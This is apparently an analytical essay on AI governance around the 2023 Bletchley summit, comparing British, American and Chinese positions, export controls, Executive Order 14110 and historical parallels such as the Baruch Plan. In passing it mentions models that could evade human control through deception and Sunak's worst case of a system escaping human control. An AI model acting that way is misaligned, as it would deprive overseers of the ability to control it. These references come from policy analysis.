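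The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. The tests would look for capabilities that endangered national security, public safety or society. The governments also planned to exchange staff, work toward shared methods and, where safe, pass results to other countries where a company would release the model. This too was voluntary, since the governments only planned to act "depending on their circumstances". But it concerned particular models that would appear the following year, and Britain had already created an institute to test them.

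| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Safety testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | 10 of those countries and the EU |
| Companies | None | Nine AI developers |
| Subject | What the dangers are and why they cross borders | Testing new models before and after release |
| Undertaking | Build shared understanding, keep talking | Build testing capacity, share methods and some results |

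China belonged to the wider group of 28 countries that described the danger, but not to the narrower group that planned to test for it. Seventeen other countries were also left out of the narrower group, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Britain had not chosen members for their ability to build advanced models, since China was far more capable of that than most of the countries inside. Of the nine countries that joined Britain, all but Singapore were treaty allies of Britain or the United States. The text referred to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests", and Sunak called the group "like-minded".

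This arrangement was politically sensible and may have been the only one that allies would accept, but it did not address Berry's warning that separate Chinese and Western methods of ensuring safety would be dangerous. No Chinese developer took part, and each government was responsible for models built in its own country, so the agreement left Chinese models to Beijing. After the summit, the signatories planned to develop common methods among themselves but had no plan to do so with China.

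### Which meetings did the Chinese delegation attend?

Accounts differ on China's part in the second day. Forrest and Devlin had written a week earlier that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to it. eNCA, a South African broadcaster, reported on the day that China had not been invited to the more sensitive closed sessions. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly.

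On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the ministry referred further questions to the British department that had organised the meeting, and that a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Horsfall also wrote that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days, but that Britain had excluded them from one meeting on safety and security risks.

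Most of these accounts are compatible because the official programme listed two parallel meetings. Wu probably attended Donelan's session with ministers and missed Sunak's session with leaders and companies. According to the UK government's record of the day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Donelan's group discussed nominating experts for a scientific report that China also supported. The record does not list who attended each session, so which one Wu attended is an inference. If it is right, reports that Britain excluded China from the whole second day were wrong, as was any impression from the Reuters headline that Wu sat with the leaders.

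It is less clear why the British kept quiet about Wu. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries. Reuters also mentioned a possible wish to present a united front and the fact that Wu ranked below the others at the leaders' session. The Chinese ministry would not say why it had not backed the statement on testing, and it is unclear whether Britain ever asked it to.

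### What China wanted

China came with its own proposal. On 18 October, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. Xi called for countries to cooperate on governing AI, and the initiative's text opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House took as a reference to American policy.

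Wu presented the initiative at Bletchley. He said that China was willing to talk about safety with all sides and to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI. He also argued that developing countries should have more say, and that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI". In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that Wu was alluding to the chip controls with this last point. Drexel also noted that Wu defended the open release of models, which benefited Chinese developers but which some people in the West were starting to consider too risky.

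Beijing also spoke of a shared problem but defined it differently. The British wanted countries to agree that certain models might be dangerous. The Chinese accepted this and added that restricting access to the technology was itself a problem for the world. The organisers partly accommodated this view. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) listed the Chinese initiative alongside other countries' proposals, and the Declaration included passages on development and the digital divide.

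Beijing may also have had unstated motives. Drexel suggested that talking about safety could give China time to develop its own AI. But some Chinese concern about the dangers was probably sincere. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had joined Western colleagues in a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought the Chinese academics might have cleared the paper with officials first.

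### Seoul and Paris

South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) listed China among the participants, but China did not sign the closing statement by ministers from 27 other countries and the EU. That statement dealt with the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Leaders had issued a separate declaration on the first day, backed by the same eleven governments that had agreed on testing at Bletchley. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, the first time in this series of summits that a Chinese developer had done so alongside Western ones.

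As the Seoul meeting opened, the American government announced a global network of safety institutes in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. TIME reported from the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, that it had members from nine countries and the European Commission. China was not a member. The network gave the narrower group from Bletchley a more permanent form and added Kenya.

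At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while Britain joined the United States in refusing. Fifteen months earlier, Sunak had presented China's signature at Bletchley as proof of his success. The French had moved the agenda away from catastrophic risk and toward access to AI, sustainability and the needs of developing countries, which were much closer to Wu's themes at Bletchley. The two summits suggest that China would attend all these meetings but was more willing to sign texts about development than detailed texts about danger.

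### Did the invitation achieve anything beyond a text?

Reviews at the time were favourable. A week after the summit, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that the British had achieved a "major diplomatic breakthrough" even though they had not come close to solving every problem. Gill, at the Institute for Government in London, thought in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the prime minister could justifiably claim some successes, but that voters were unlikely to notice.

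The most lasting result involving China was a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. All the countries at Bletchley backed it, and Sunak said each had promised to nominate experts. A year after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted it among British initiatives that had "gathered global traction", and the full report appeared in January 2025. The project suited two countries that distrust each other, because scientists can assess published evidence together without either government revealing what its models can do. Britain might have recruited Chinese scientists without inviting a Chinese minister, but getting Beijing to nominate anyone officially would have been harder.

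There is little sign that Bletchley changed Chinese policy. China had already issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, before Britain invited it, and was regulating the technology faster than Britain was. Chinese regulators published a framework for governing AI in September 2024, and Brookings, an American think tank, hoped the Bletchley process could build on such domestic measures.

People who doubted the value of the invitation had a larger objection, that relations between Washington and Beijing would decide everything. Drexel said that anyone who thought the two countries were "coming together on AI" had missed the real story, since the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China". He added that, in American diplomats' experience, China tended to use shared concerns such as the climate as bargaining chips in wider dealings with them. Robert Trager, an AI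 governance researcher at Oxford, replied by pointing to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported while they were enemies.

Trager is right that rivals can cooperate on a narrow problem. But when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, both already had large nuclear arsenals, and both gained if other countries did not acquire them. In 2023 China was behind in AI and Washington was trying to keep it there, so a limit on advanced models would have affected the two countries very differently. Drexel thought China might become keener on strict safety rules if its leaders decided they could not catch up, but Britain had no means of leading them to that conclusion.

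Since then Beijing has put more effort into its own international AI body. In July 2026 Xi presented the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization as a milestone. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the organization aims to provide infrastructure and skills to developing countries, and none of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy.

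## How far was Washington's view in 2023 one of rivalry?

Congress was treating AI as part of a contest with China five years before Sunak set up his taskforce. The defence authorization act it passed in summer 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for controlling exports of commercial technology. Raimondo later used that authority to keep advanced AI chips from China.

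During 2023, the Biden administration also obtained safety promises from American companies, ordered developers to report on their largest models, founded a safety institute and agreed with Xi Jinping to hold talks on AI. Washington therefore saw AI as more than a contest with China, but it is harder to judge how much weight rivalry and safety each carried in its policy.

### The Commission's warning

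Congress and the executive branch chose the Commission's fifteen members, who included technologists, business executives and national security professionals. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, they worked in a bipartisan way. The chair was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) told Congress: "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." It called China the most serious competitor and cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The commissioners feared that rivals would use AI to threaten infrastructure, spread disinformation and wage war, and they accused China of already using it to violate human rights. They thought the government should concentrate for the time being on narrow systems, which do particular tasks, and not on artificial general intelligence,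 which would match people at all intellectual tasks. They worried mainly about what an adversary might do with AI and did not prioritise Sunak's most extreme case, a system that escapes human control.

In their final report in March 2021, the commissioners warned that "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. They also wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War.

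Even so, the commissioners thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology, Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that they also took up, in some form, arms control experts' proposals that humans should keep control of every decision to use nuclear weapons and that Washington should discuss the danger of automated escalation with Russia and China. These were shared dangers, but of a kind familiar from the Cold War.

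### Chips and investment

The Commission could only advise, but its view of China had supporters high in the Biden administration. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a conference held by a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work. The Commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Sullivan said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the United States should keep as large a lead as it could.

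Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued the first broad controls. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so each chip has to calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with the others. The rules required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell China chips that exceeded a limit on both speeds. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed versions for Chinese customers that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

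Officials closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test, so that computing power alone could bring a chip under the controls. The new rules also covered resale and more chipmaking machinery. Henshall reported that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

In August 2023 Biden also signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese companies that worked on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that the order's concerns included AI products that might advance the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern". To issue it, Biden declared a national emergency, which is formally the kind of exceptional measure that securitization theorists look for. No British minister did anything comparable about AI that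 year, but American presidents declare such emergencies routinely because the law that lets them restrict foreign transactions requires it.

Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, thought many American officials hoped that export restrictions would "be enough when it comes to governance", but he doubted it. His remark concerns their priorities. An official can believe that AI may cause a catastrophe and still think the best protection is to keep the chips among allies.

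### What members of Congress said

Senior members of both parties brought up China when they discussed domestic AI policy, but they drew different lessons from the rivalry. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, presented a plan for AI legislation in June 2023 and warned that the Chinese Communist Party might get ahead and set the rules if America did not. Two months earlier, the Republican senator Mike Rounds had said at a hearing that he thought pausing AI development while competitors moved ahead was the greater risk.

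The agreement between the parties predated ChatGPT. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that advancing AI for national security was "a bipartisan topic and priority". In January 2023 the House voted by 365 to 65, an unusually large majority, to set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

Members of both parties also spoke about extreme risks unrelated to a race. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by American and Chinese officials and experts. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, said in 2024 that even a one in a thousand chance of AI ending humanity was too large to ignore. That year two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent warned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" could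 misuse frontier AI to cause widespread harm. Sunak's similar list in October 2023 included terrorists and criminals but no foreign states.

These quotations cannot show how common such worries were in Congress, because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left competition between the United States and China for others to study. Most of the statements by members of Congress also date from 2024. The collection does show that worrying about catastrophe was respectable in both parties, and that lawmakers could do so while also being suspicious of China.

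### Promises and a reporting rule

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team their models (test them by attacking them as an adversary would), reduce harmful capabilities and protect unreleased models from theft. The promise to prevent theft fitted both the shared-danger view and the rivalry view, since the thief might be a criminal or the Chinese state.

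Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, is thirty-six pages long and covers subjects from hiring to health care (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Its most important rule for frontier AI applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any developer was then known to have used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the trained parameters and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

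The order's definition of a dangerous model was close to the British one. It covered models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Washington acted on these shared dangers with more legal force than London did. Raimondo told the Bletchley audience that her department would "ask" developers for the information, but Harris said the government would require it, and the order did.

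Under this obligation, developers had to report test results but did not need permission to release a model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare the requirement to ordinary practice in the drug and aviation industries, and do not think it required securitization.

The order also reflected rivalry with China. Biden imposed the reporting rule under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. In another provision, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Officials worried about China had reason to want this information, because a Chinese laboratory that could not buy the best chips might still rent them.

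### A safety institute and a wider definition of safety

Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute at Bletchley on 1 November. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Department of Commerce (2023) said it would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help to develop standards for testing models and for identifying AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers, and work with Britain's own AI Safety Institute. Much of the expertise would come from a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits, whereas Britain had started by hiring its own researchers to examine models.

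The Commerce Department was now pursuing both of the year's main American approaches to AI. Its export bureau was restricting China's supply of chips while its standards laboratory prepared to study dangers that threatened China as much as anyone. Raimondo saw no conflict between the two, telling the summit that "even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions to ..." She cited the nuclear age, when the superpowers had cooperated on assurance. She also, in effect, wanted every country to keep dangerous AI "out of the wrong hands", but did not say whose, so Wu Zhaohui and an American export-control officer could both have agreed while thinking of different people.

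In a speech at the American embassy in London on the same day, Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence and demanded global action (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She argued that other harms were already occurring which, to the people affected, "also feel existential". Her examples included an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said that a proper definition of safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

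British trade unions and civil society groups had been making a similar complaint about Sunak's agenda for weeks. But Harris criticized it only by implication, and she brought policies of her own. Ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to protecting workers' rights and other public interests. Thirty countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, though China had not. She called for legislation, arguing that without strong oversight some companies put profit before public safety, whereas Sunak was refusing to "rush to regulate".

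Harris did not mention China in the speech. The disagreement with London that week was over which harms should count as a matter of safety, so it does not fit a simple contrast between shared danger and rivalry. Much of the Biden administration's AI policy came from civil rights and consumer protection, which deal with harms to particular people, often caused by American companies or public agencies. Sunak promised to study such harms too, but he did not make them his main concern.

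The White House also wanted credit for leading. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) quoted Harris as hoping that America's "bold action" would be "inspiring and instructive to other nations", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presented the measures as proof of American leadership. This was a milder kind of competition, over who writes the rules, and Sunak was taking part in it too.

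### Talks with Beijing

Two weeks after Bletchley, on 15 November, Biden met Xi in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. Biden also stressed that the countries were "in competition", and said he would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against American security.

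The Carnegie Endowment called the agreement on AI a "modest deliverable" because neither government had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover, and the Chinese account was vaguer than the American one. The two sides had some common ground, since American and Chinese documents both warned that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. They were further apart on weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* describes a Chinese report that put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography, while Biden's officials treated chemical and biological weapons as a separate danger to national security.

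The agreement weakens any claim that Washington refused on principle to discuss AI safety with its rival. The American ambassador had distanced her government from Sunak's invitation to Wu, but a fortnight later the president made a similar approach himself. The agreement also shows how Biden's officials combined the two views. They wanted to stay ahead of China and to prevent the contest from ending in disaster, as American presidents had wanted with the Soviet Union. The weakness of this approach was that Beijing had to discuss safety with a government that was limiting its access to the technology, and Washington did not offer to ease its chip restrictions in return.

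### What a count of words can show

Officials' speeches can support almost any view of American policy if one chooses the right ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to select their twenty-five texts more systematically. They took news articles from CNN and *The New York Times*, and searched government departments' websites for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They said they kept texts with contradictory views so as not to favour a hypothesis.

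They then labelled passages with thirty codes, using the text-analysis program Atlas.ti. They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They also recorded which codes occurred together. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575 and "regulation" 457.

The pairings are the best evidence for the article's distinction between threats and risks. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. American writers on AI seem to have used two overlapping vocabularies with different remedies. The table gives the share of all codings in three official documents, where the article reports it.

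| Code | Biden's executive order (2023) | The Commission's report | Congressional Research Service report (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 42.24% | not given | not given |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | not given |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Adversary | not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

The last column shows why the scores in the others should be read with caution. The Congressional Research Service is a non-partisan body that explains issues to legislators and has no policy of its own to promote. Its report scored four times as high on "militarization" as the Commission's did, very likely because its subject was AI and national security. The code partly measures a document's topic, so a high score alone does not show that its author wants an arms race.

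The number that most strongly suggests an obsession with rivalry, the 696 mentions of China in the Commission's report, seems to come from a different report than the one cited. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the interim report of November 2019, which a university library's catalogue lists at 96 pages, about a quarter of them references. That report would need about seven mentions per page to reach 696, but China comes up only about six times from the table of contents to the ninth page. The two researchers probably used the final report of 2021, which had 756 pages, so 696 mentions would be unremarkable. They may instead have used the Commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* of October 2020.

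Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that threat-based documents belong mostly to Trump's first term. If they coded the final report, their leading example appeared in the second month of Biden's presidency. The commissioners had begun work under Trump, so this would not make it a Democratic document, but it would weaken the pattern. Trump's own order of December 2020 on the government's use of AI also weakens it, because they found that order closer to the language of risk.

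A 756-page report has more room to mention China than a 36-page order, so the percentages are the better comparison than raw counts. The percentages still depend on one team's judgement about which label fits a passage, and the article reports no test of whether another reader would have chosen the same labels.

Guo and Zhang mapped neighbouring words and reached a compatible result. They found that the American texts defined the problem mainly in terms of "risk", with "harm" and "risk mitigation" close to "safety". They read this as a preference for managing risks sector by sector. Two different methods therefore found a substantial American vocabulary of risk, which makes it hard to argue that Washington talked only about a race.

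Neither method measures a text's effects. A few paragraphs of the chip rules affected China's AI companies more than many pages about strategic competition did, but a count gives each coded passage the same weight. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list no export rule among their references. They also coded no British documents, so their figures describe a division within Washington and don't show how far Washington's view was from London's.

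Officials may also have stressed rivalry with China more in private than in published documents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who recalled that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The officials also discussed ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the journalists wrote that "every move, every risk" was calculated to keep China from winning. They were summarizing past conversations with unnamed officials, and those who brief reporters on strategy may be the ones most concerned with China. If the journalists' account is even roughly right, the published documents understate how much rivalry shaped the administration's choices.

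### Laws, money and staff

The two American policies differed most clearly in the law, staff and money behind them. The export controls were based on a statute, and the Commerce Department had licensing officers and enforcement agents to apply them. In August 2022 Biden had also signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which had support from both parties and provided about $52 billion, mostly for making chips in the United States. Companies that took the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years.

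The safety policy had much less money and legal force behind it than the policy of competing with China. The companies' commitments were voluntary, and the talks with Beijing had no date. Congress had passed no law establishing the institute, and first funded it in March 2024, with about $10 million. Biden imposed the reporting rule without a vote in Congress, so his successor could remove it the same way. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

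In London the balance was nearly the reverse. A 2021 law let ministers block foreign takeovers of AI companies, and British officials distrusted Beijing, but Britain had no policy of its own for slowing China's progress in AI. Its new money and staff for frontier AI went to the taskforce, which had £100 million and the prime minister's personal interest. Both governments in 2023 believed that advanced models might cause a catastrophe and that China was a strategic problem, but they differed in which belief already had laws, budgets and agencies behind it. In Washington these supported rivalry with China, while efforts to address the shared danger depended on promises and an executive order. In London the shared danger had a new institution but no statute, and rivalry with China limited whom Britain would work with.

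## Does each country's position in the AI race explain the difference?

One explanation for the contrast between London and Washington in 2023 is that each government did what suited a country in its position.

### The argument step by step

The argument compares Britain, as a middle power, with the two contenders for the lead in AI, the United States and China.

Officials in a country that could win the AI race see anything that slows their own developers as a possible loss. They also fear what the rival would do with a lead. If Washington slows its companies and Beijing does not, the United States loses ground and the danger remains, because the untested model would be Chinese instead. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way. Each side might accept a joint slowdown if it could check that the other was complying, but each would then have to let the other inspect its laboratories.

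A middle power's companies will not lead however fast they go, so its government gives up little by being careful. A catastrophe would still reach its people, probably from a model that someone else built, and its own laws offer limited protection against that. But it can bring the contenders together and gain some say over rules that others would otherwise set for it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one percentage point and the chance that the United States leads from 60% to 45%. An American president would have to weigh the lower risk of catastrophe against the lower chance of leading. A British prime minister would get the same reduction in risk without giving up any chance of leading, because Britain had none. The two could therefore disagree about the slowdown even if they agreed about the danger.

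Britain's position in the AI race only partly explains its shared-danger view. British ministers would much rather American companies led than Chinese ones, so they have a stake in the race through their ally. Slower progress would also delay the productivity gains they were promising in the spring of 2023. London had less to lose than Washington by adopting the shared-danger view, but its position in the race did not force it to do so.

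### How far apart were the three countries?

Britain was far behind the United States and China in both AI models and private investment in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute HAI, counted 61 notable AI models from American institutions, 15 from Chinese ones and eight from French ones, which put France third. Private investors put $67.2 billion into American AI that year, nearly 8.7 times the Chinese figure by Stanford HAI's calculation and 17.8 times the British one according to its summary of the same data. Sunak's claim that Britain ranked third in technology therefore holds for investment but not for this count of models.

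| | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2023 | 61 | 15 | Fewer than France's 8 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2023 | $67.2 billion | About $7.7 billion | About $3.8 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | About $4.5 billion (2024) |
| Data centres, latest count | 5,427 | 449 | About 525 |

The 2025 model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They depend on a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Epoch keeps adding older models to it, so year-to-year changes are only approximate. Investment figures understate China's effort because they leave out state money. The number of data centres, reported by Quartz, is the least useful measure because it counts small and vast sites equally, which puts Britain ahead of China.

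China has come much closer to the United States in AI since 2023. The Next Web (2026) reported that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by less than three percentage points, although American private investment was 23 times as large. Britain has not gained ground in the same way.

The gap in computing power is even wider. An independent review for the British government found in 2023 that Britain had only 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Stanford HAI estimates the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of measure. The British government's largest AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of about that power, or roughly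 0.03% of the total. Companies have many more chips in Britain than the government does, but ministers cannot direct them to a national project.

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Nearly all of these suppliers rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Huawei's share is small but growing. American companies design most of the chips, and the factories need American tools, so Washington could write export controls that worked outside the United States. Britain's main asset in the industry is Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones. Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, which listed its shares in New York in 2023 although British ministers had pressed for London.

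### Who owns DeepMind?

DeepMind is the best reason to think Britain might have been more than a middle power. It started in London in 2010 and became the country's most influential AI company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own American research group, Google Brain, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's headquarters stayed in London, but Google's managers in California control the budget, the chips and the release of new models. If British ministers had wanted to race, they would have had to rely on an American-owned company. Stanford HAI's count of models by organisation lists DeepMind's under Google, which had twelve in 2025. Its count by country goes by where the authors' institutions are, so one model can count for several countries, but Britain's total was still one.

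Also, because Google owned DeepMind, British ministers did not have to protect it as the national rival to OpenAI, though they wanted to keep its jobs, taxes and skilled people in Britain. That made it easier to host a summit on the dangers of models like the ones DeepMind was building. If DeepMind had still been British-owned in 2023, its owners would probably have asked the government for help in competing, and Sunak might have found it harder to scrutinise the whole industry.

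### What did Britain stand to gain?

The idea that Britain could make up for its weakness by convening others predates Sunak's government. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to 2018, when a House of Lords committee took evidence on how little investors were spending on British AI compared with American and Chinese AI. The committee concluded that Britain could "actively define a realistic role for itself" or become a "passive observer". One such role was hosting a global summit in London by the end of 2019. British politicians were making the structural argument about their own country five years before Bletchley.

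But the summit they had in mind was about ethics. The same committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Britain's position in the AI race was a reason for it to host a summit, but didn't determine the subject.

Leaving the European Union made this kind of role more attractive. In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the technology secretary, wrote that leaving gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". The government's AI strategy that year promised to make the country "a global AI superpower". In June 2023 Sunak said at London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He could offer companies and governments a place to meet and people who understood AI.

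Britain also had a financial interest in emphasizing safety. OpenAI announced that month that it would open its first office outside the United States in London. The decision shows that talk of safety had not put the company off, as some ministers might have feared. It doesn't show that such talk attracted the company, which had other good reasons to choose London, above all the city's researchers.

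The early access that three companies promised in June was perhaps the most valuable thing for a country that could not build such models itself. British officials would learn before the public what the next models could do, including for spies and hackers. The cost of training models was rising quickly. Stanford HAI estimated that OpenAI used $78 million worth of computing to train GPT-4 and that Google used $191 million worth for Gemini Ultra. Sunak's taskforce had £100 million, about $125 million at the time, so its whole budget would not have bought the computing for one Gemini Ultra, but it could pay for a good team to test other companies' models. The taskforce had begun in April with the aim of building "sovereign" capability, and its turn toward testing made sense on that budget.

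Hobson and Corry argue that any idea of a common global interest reflects the positions of particular states, so it would be odd if Britain's did not. Ministers' sincerity is better judged by what they did when British interests conflicted with reducing the shared danger, and their refusal to make testing compulsory counts against them.

### Why appeals to humanity fail

Nathan Sears blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of appeals made on behalf of humanity. In his view, a middle power can make such an appeal, but the rival great powers decide whether it succeeds. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and presented a paper on the same theme the following March. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, an online tribute, collects summaries of his work.

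Sears called the pattern "macrosecuritization failure". Someone with a reasonable claim to speak with authority warns that a danger threatens human survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove it. His explanation is that governments hear two accounts at once, one of a danger to humanity that calls for mutual restraint and one of a danger to the nation that calls for strength. If the second account prevails among the great powers, they come to fear each other more than the common danger.

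Sears thought three things decided which account prevailed: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and interests of the domestic groups pressing each view, and the beliefs of political leaders. He did full case studies of the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014, and looked more briefly at others, including the ozone layer and climate change. According to a summary of the results by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, in *Nathan Sears* (2023), the great powers had agreed to act on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on AI, climate change or a ban on nuclear weapons.

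In other work Sears asked which states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. Of the eight leading states he examined, only the United States, China and Russia could. Britain could not, despite its nuclear weapons. On this theory Sunak could start the argument at Bletchley, but its outcome would depend on Biden and Xi. The American and Chinese governments both signed the Declaration, but neither committed to extraordinary action, so the summit would still have counted as a failure by Sears's definition.

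### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to control atomic energy is the closest case to AI, because one power was ahead and the other was trying to catch up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces that attempt in detail.

In 1944, before anyone had used the atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it. The idea of international control spread quickly after Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, drew up an American plan. An international authority would own all the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, spreading the plants among several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. The Americans would hand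 over their bombs and factories in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted and who knew little about atomic matters, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch made the plan tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to block it. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans had revealed anything comparable.

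Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Five days after Baruch spoke in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every state would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect, when only the United States had any, and the veto would stay.

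By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto. Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes Stalin's refusal partly to his unwillingness to lock in an American advantage, even briefly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it to. The two countries together had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

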